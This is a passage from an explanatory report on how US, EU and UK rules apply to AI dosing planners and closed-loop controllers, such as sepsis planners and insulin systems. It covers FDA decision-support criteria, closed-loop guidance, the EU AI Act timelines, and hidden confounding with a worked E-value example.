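3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

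The criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is non-binding guidance. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a small correction to the January 6 version, which replaced the 2022 guidance.

Under the first criterion, the FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, even if the software checks them only every 30 minutes. The FDA also treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from a hospital record as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements.

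The third criterion allows a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a specific directive. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

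The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, and by listing the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show any problems with the data, such as missing or corrupted readings.

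These disclosures are not enough if the decision is urgent. The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can therefore avoid oversight, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

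Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changes. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. The change on single recommendations could matter a lot for routine prescribing, but it matters little for planners in intensive care because they also fail other criteria.

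### Applying the criteria to two planners

| Criterion | Sepsis planner that advises a doctor | Insulin controller that acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No signals or patterns | Probably fails, because it uses repeated vital signs | Fails, because continuous glucose readings are a pattern |
| 2. Medical information only | Laboratory results pass, but patterns of vital signs probably fail | Fails for the same reason |
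| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails if it shows one dose, but could pass with a list | Fails, because it gives the dose itself |
| 4. Independent review | Fails, because septic shock is urgent | Fails, because nobody reviews each dose |

Both are therefore devices. The FDA gives similar examples of devices, including software that detects sepsis from patient records and raises an alert, and a calculator that shows a person with diabetes how much insulin to take with a meal.

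A developer could try to redesign the sepsis planner to qualify for the exemption. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software looks similar: it interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. A planner that used only laboratory results and offered three doses might meet the first three criteria, but it would still fail the fourth if doctors used it to treat septic shock.

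Software that calculates antibiotic doses is harder to classify. Two vancomycin levels could count as separate results, but the FDA treats a series of troponin blood tests over 24 hours as a pattern. If the agency regarded the vancomycin levels as separate results and the dosing decision as not urgent, software with a misspecified patient model could reach hospitals without FDA review. Its maker would have to explain the model to clinicians, who would have to spot the error themselves.

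Explanations may not be enough to help clinicians catch unsafe advice. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, physicians paid the explanations little extra attention when the advice was unsafe. The FDA says that developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for the advice, but it does not ask developers to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch.

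### What the FDA recommends for closed-loop devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices such as insulin controllers and systems that adjust fluid or vasopressors in response to blood pressure. It doesn't cover a sepsis planner that only advises. The guidance is non-binding, but manufacturers must follow the FDA's quality management rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026.

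The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse three groups of hazards:

- **Patient.** People respond differently to the same dose, one person's response changes over time, and other treatments can interfere. Manufacturers should also identify where the device departs from usual care, for example by relying on one measured variable when clinicians would assess the whole patient.
- **Device.** A sensor can be noisy or inaccurate, messages can arrive late, and a pump can deliver a different amount from the one the algorithm commanded. A supplier may also change a component after the manufacturer has tested it.
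- **Use.** People may monitor a reliable device less closely, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to choose a dose. The agency suggests that trainees experience automation failures in simulation, so that they learn to respond to them.

The guidance recommends safety limits close to those in existing controllers. Manufacturers should consider upper and lower limits on the dose, a limit on how fast it changes, and a limit on the total delivered over time. The total should include what the body "has not yet responded to", which for insulin means insulin on board. In one of the guidance's examples, a closed-loop anaesthesia device should not deliver gas with less than 21 percent oxygen. For insulin and vasopressors, the guidance leaves the numerical limits to manufacturers, who should describe how the device keeps to the rate and total amount on the drug's label.

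The fallback mode must give the user enough time to react and must not interfere with the user taking over treatment. The FDA also recommends logging the device's variables and all mode changes, clinician interventions and user inputs, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure. Such a log would show that a nurse lowered a dose, but the FDA doesn't recommend recording her reason.

Testing should cover normal use and foreseeable worst cases, such as sensor failure, the highest delivery rates and a sudden change in another treatment. Manufacturers can also check that the device meets its specifications at every combination of adjustable settings. An insulin controller with five settings, each tested at a low, middle and high value, has 243 combinations. Running each combination through nine scenarios with ten virtual patients takes 21,870 simulations, which is practical on a computer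 but impossible in a clinical trial.

The FDA expects that the patient model used to test a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it. It also recommends checking a model against data that were not used to build it. A planner evaluated only in its own patient model would not meet these expectations. If an infusion was adjusted hourly in a clinical study but the device adjusts it more often, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer consider how the more frequent adjustments affect safety.

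When a device's instructions tell users to recognise a dangerous condition and intervene, the FDA also wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The child in the KidsAP trial had a seizure after the parents had acknowledged alarms for three hours. A test in which wide-awake parents responded promptly in an office would have missed that risk, and the FDA acknowledges that some errors appear only in real use.

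The FDA states that the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks manufacturers who use machine learning to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, and to discuss their test plans with the agency. Fewer published expectations therefore apply to a controller with a learned patient model than to one with physiological equations, although errors in the learned model may be harder to find.

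### The standard behind the guidance

Much of the engineering detail is in IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers. The guidance refers to the 2020 edition for fallback modes, logging, alarms, usability and the analysis of disturbances. It also uses the standard's measures of a controller's response. If a controller has to raise mean blood pressure from 55 to 70 mm Hg and the pressure reaches 76 before settling at 71, the overshoot is 6 mm Hg, the steady-state deviation is 1 mm Hg, and the settling time is how long the pressure takes to stabilize.

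Manufacturers can follow the standard or use an equivalent method. The standard describes a process for specifying and testing a controller, so it doesn't define the right blood pressure for the patient.

### Binding controls on insulin systems, and rules for models that change

The US regulation 21 CFR 862.1356 specifically covers interoperable automated glycemic controllers, which are insulin controllers that work with other makers' sensors and pumps. It places them in the middle of three risk classes and sets binding special controls. The manufacturer must have clinical data that represent the intended users and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. It must also specify which sensors and pumps are good enough to connect, and show that treatment stays safe and that the device logs critical events when a connection fails. The FDA can require further data collection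 after sale to look for rare harms that a trial of KidsAP's size would probably miss.

The agency's final guidance of November 2023 on the credibility of computational models sets out how much evidence a simulation needs. The manufacturer defines the question the model will help answer, then considers how much the answer depends on the model and how serious a wrong answer would be. A simulation that replaces a clinical test of maximum insulin doses therefore needs stronger evidence than one that helps choose a screen layout. The guidance covers models based on physical or physiological mechanisms, such as the equations of an insulin simulator, but not stand-alone machine learning models, such as a sepsis transition table learned from records.

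A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer update an authorised device without a new application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely effects. Congress created this option in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. Such a plan suits dosing software that needs refitting to a hospital's patients, because each refit could otherwise require a new application.

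But the test in the plan has to be able to detect harm. In the earlier override example, the clinicians' correct decisions made a helpful drug look worse in the new records. If the retrained planner were tested only against those records, the update would pass.

A separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of AI-enabled devices, including training data, validation, labelling and monitoring after sale. It doesn't take effect until the agency finalises it, so developers need to check its status before relying on it.

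### Device classes and AI duties in the European Union

The EU regulates these planners as medical devices first. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration, and in class III, the highest, if such a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A planner that recommends vasopressor doses in septic shock would very likely be in class III. Rule 22 also puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III if their diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient.

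In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it is sold. Class III devices generally also need a clinical investigation. The class depends on the harm that a wrong decision could do, so an advisory sepsis planner faces a stricter test than its advisory role might suggest.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* concludes that most AI-enabled medical devices are high-risk under this rule.

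Some insulin controllers may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and European Commission guidelines of February 2025 exclude some established optimisation methods. The maker of a controller that uses fixed physiological equations could argue that the controller isn't an AI system under the Act. That argument would be much harder for a planner that uses a neural network as its patient model.

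For high-risk systems, three duties bear most directly on planning:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider has to identify known and foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
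- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** The provider has to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort the data it learns from.

The duty on learning systems applies directly to planners that retrain on records shaped by their own recommendations. The oversight duty provides less protection than it appears to when a device works overnight, because a pump's clear display and stop button don't help a wearer who is asleep.

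### When the EU duties start, and what could still change

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. The date for devices is a year later than originally planned, according to Taylor Wessing.

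The law amending the EU AI Act keeps medical devices under the full set of high-risk requirements. The Act divides product laws into two lists. Products in Section A have to meet these requirements directly, while most of the requirements don't apply directly to products in Section B. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that industrial AI was exempted after sustained pressure from Germany.

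The Commission can limit specific duties under the law, including those on risk management, data and human oversight, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Parliament and Council gave it until August 2, 2027 to specify where this applies. The duty on AI training is also looser, as providers and organisations that use AI must support their staff's understanding of it but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

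Under a grace period, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling the system under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A hospital may want the patient model refitted if the model's drug clearances do not match those of its patients. If refitting counts as a significant change, the manufacturer would have to meet all the new requirements to correct the error, and could be tempted to leave the old patient model in place.

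Medical devices may still move to Section B through a different law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would make this change and simplify the device regulations. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted further rules applying them. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing those rules.

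Gleiss Lutz concluded from the May 2026 agreement on the amending law that the move would not happen, whereas Taylor Wessing expects the question to be settled mainly through the device reform. Taylor Wessing's reading is more convincing because the reform is a separate bill and was still a proposal in mid-2026. Until it passes, manufacturers have to plan for both sets of rules.

### The United Kingdom

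In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software mainly under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These rules derive from older EU law and leave much decision-support software in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it intends to move many of these products into higher classes. Until those changes take effect, an advisory planner could face a much lighter check in Britain than in the EU.

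Since June 2025, the MHRA has required manufacturers to collect and review safety data more systematically after a device is sold, and to report serious incidents faster. This helps when a device causes a visible failure, such as an insulin overdose, but is less useful when a sepsis planner slightly raises mortality, because no single death would look like a device failure.

The agency runs a test programme called the AI Airlock, in which developers and regulators work through problems with real products. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare, with advice due in 2026. Both inform future rules but don't themselves impose duties on manufacturers.

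Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulations, so the proposed EU reform would matter there too. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes that proposal but not the MHRA's own policy on AI.

### Which failure each requirement addresses

| Failure | US requirement or recommendation | EU requirement | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong forecast leads to an excessive dose | Limits on dose, total and rate of change | Risk management | Manufacturers choose the numbers |
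| Patients differ from the patient model | Worst-case tests and evidence for the model's credibility | Representative data and robustness | The credibility guidance leaves out stand-alone learned models |
| A sensor or connection fails | Fallback mode and special controls for insulin systems | Robustness to faults | No fallback dose suits every patient |
| Clinicians accept bad advice | Independent review or testing with users | Human oversight | No minimum share of errors that users must catch |
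| The model becomes outdated | Change control plans | Monitoring after sale | Refitting may end the EU grace period |
| The planner looks good in its own model | A separate, independently checked model | Clinical investigation for most class III devices | No standard for off-policy evaluation |
| Hidden confounding | No explicit test | Examination of data for bias | No explicit proof that treatment effects are right |

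The rules are strongest for failures that engineers can create on purpose. They can disconnect a sensor, enter a meal incorrectly or simulate a patient who responds twice as strongly to insulin, then check what the device does. Nobody can create hidden confounding this way unless they already know what the records omit.

### Does any rule require proof against hidden confounding?

None of the rules or guidance described here expressly requires a developer to show that a planner is free of hidden confounding. The FDA's closed-loop guidance mentions "confounding factors", but it uses the term for things that disturb a sensor, such as another treatment.

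The AI Act comes closest to addressing confounding. Article 10 requires providers to use representative data and to look for biases that could affect health and safety, and a regulator could reasonably treat confounding as such a bias. But a provider could meet the usual standards for data and accuracy and still sell a planner that withholds a helpful drug. In the earlier drug example, the records could contain no mistakes and represent the hospital's patients perfectly, and the model would pass an accuracy test.

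Clinical studies can expose the error even if no rule mentions it. The planner predicts that 18 percent of patients will die if nobody receives the drug, but 30 percent would. A study that followed the planner's advice in 100 patients would have roughly an 84 percent chance of finding mortality significantly above the forecast, even without a comparison group. About four more patients would also die than under usual care, so a developer should look for the error before anyone follows the advice.

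One way to do so is to ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the planner's preference. Epidemiologists use a number called the E-value:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Here $RR$ is the recorded death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. In the example it is 33.6 divided by 18, or 1.87, which gives an E-value of about 3.1. A hidden factor could explain all of the apparent harm if it was 3.1 times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and made death 3.1 times as likely. Severity exceeds 3.1 on both counts, since sicker patients were four times as common in the treated group and died five times as often as the others.

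The developer wouldn't know those last two numbers, because the records don't contain severity. But intensive-care doctors could judge whether bedside impressions might have an influence that strong, and in this case many would probably say yes. An E-value can't prove that a planner is safe, but a regulator could require one with almost no extra work and refuse a trial if the planner's advice rested on a difference that ordinary clinical judgement could explain.

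### Arguments for lighter and stricter rules

The first argument for lighter rules is that delay keeps patients from benefiting from these systems. Children in the KidsAP trial spent about two more hours a day in the target glucose range with the closed loop. They would go without that benefit while a manufacturer completed paperwork that didn't make the system safer. The FDA also notes that closed-loop devices can make treatment more consistent and reduce caregivers' workload.

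Overlapping rules also use up scarce expertise. MedTech Dive reports that the EU had designated only 51 notified bodies by October 2025. If two laws require the same risk analysis in different formats, assessing it twice adds little protection and leaves notified bodies less time for other devices. MedTech Europe argued for letting manufacturers meet the AI requirements through device law alone.

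Strict rules on updates can preserve errors. The tobramycin models described earlier were more than ten years old and predicted peak concentrations poorly under current dosing. If regulators make refitting expensive, manufacturers have a reason to keep such models in use.

Supporters of stricter rules can argue that device law was not written for learned models. The European Parliament and Council justify the AI Act's separate requirements by pointing to specific risks, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. The US exemption for decision support also relies on clinicians to review advice, but evidence on automation bias suggests they may miss subtle errors.

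The strongest reason to require evidence before sale is that monitoring can take too long to detect a harmful planner. In the confounding example, even a randomised comparison would need about 1,800 patients in each group to detect the harm, and by then the planner would have caused about 76 additional deaths. Routine monitoring without random assignment would probably take longer.

The arguments for lighter approval and for prospective trials apply to different planners. A faulty insulin forecast conflicts with the next glucose readings, so a manufacturer can test an update quickly and withdraw it if glucose control gets worse. Lighter approval of such updates is reasonable if the dose limits stay fixed. A sepsis planner that learned treatment effects from old records can be wrong for years without any single reading contradicting it, so the case for a prospective trial before routine use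 is much stronger. Current rules classify planners mainly by urgency, autonomy and the severity of possible harm, so two planners can fall into the same class even when errors in one are much harder to detect.
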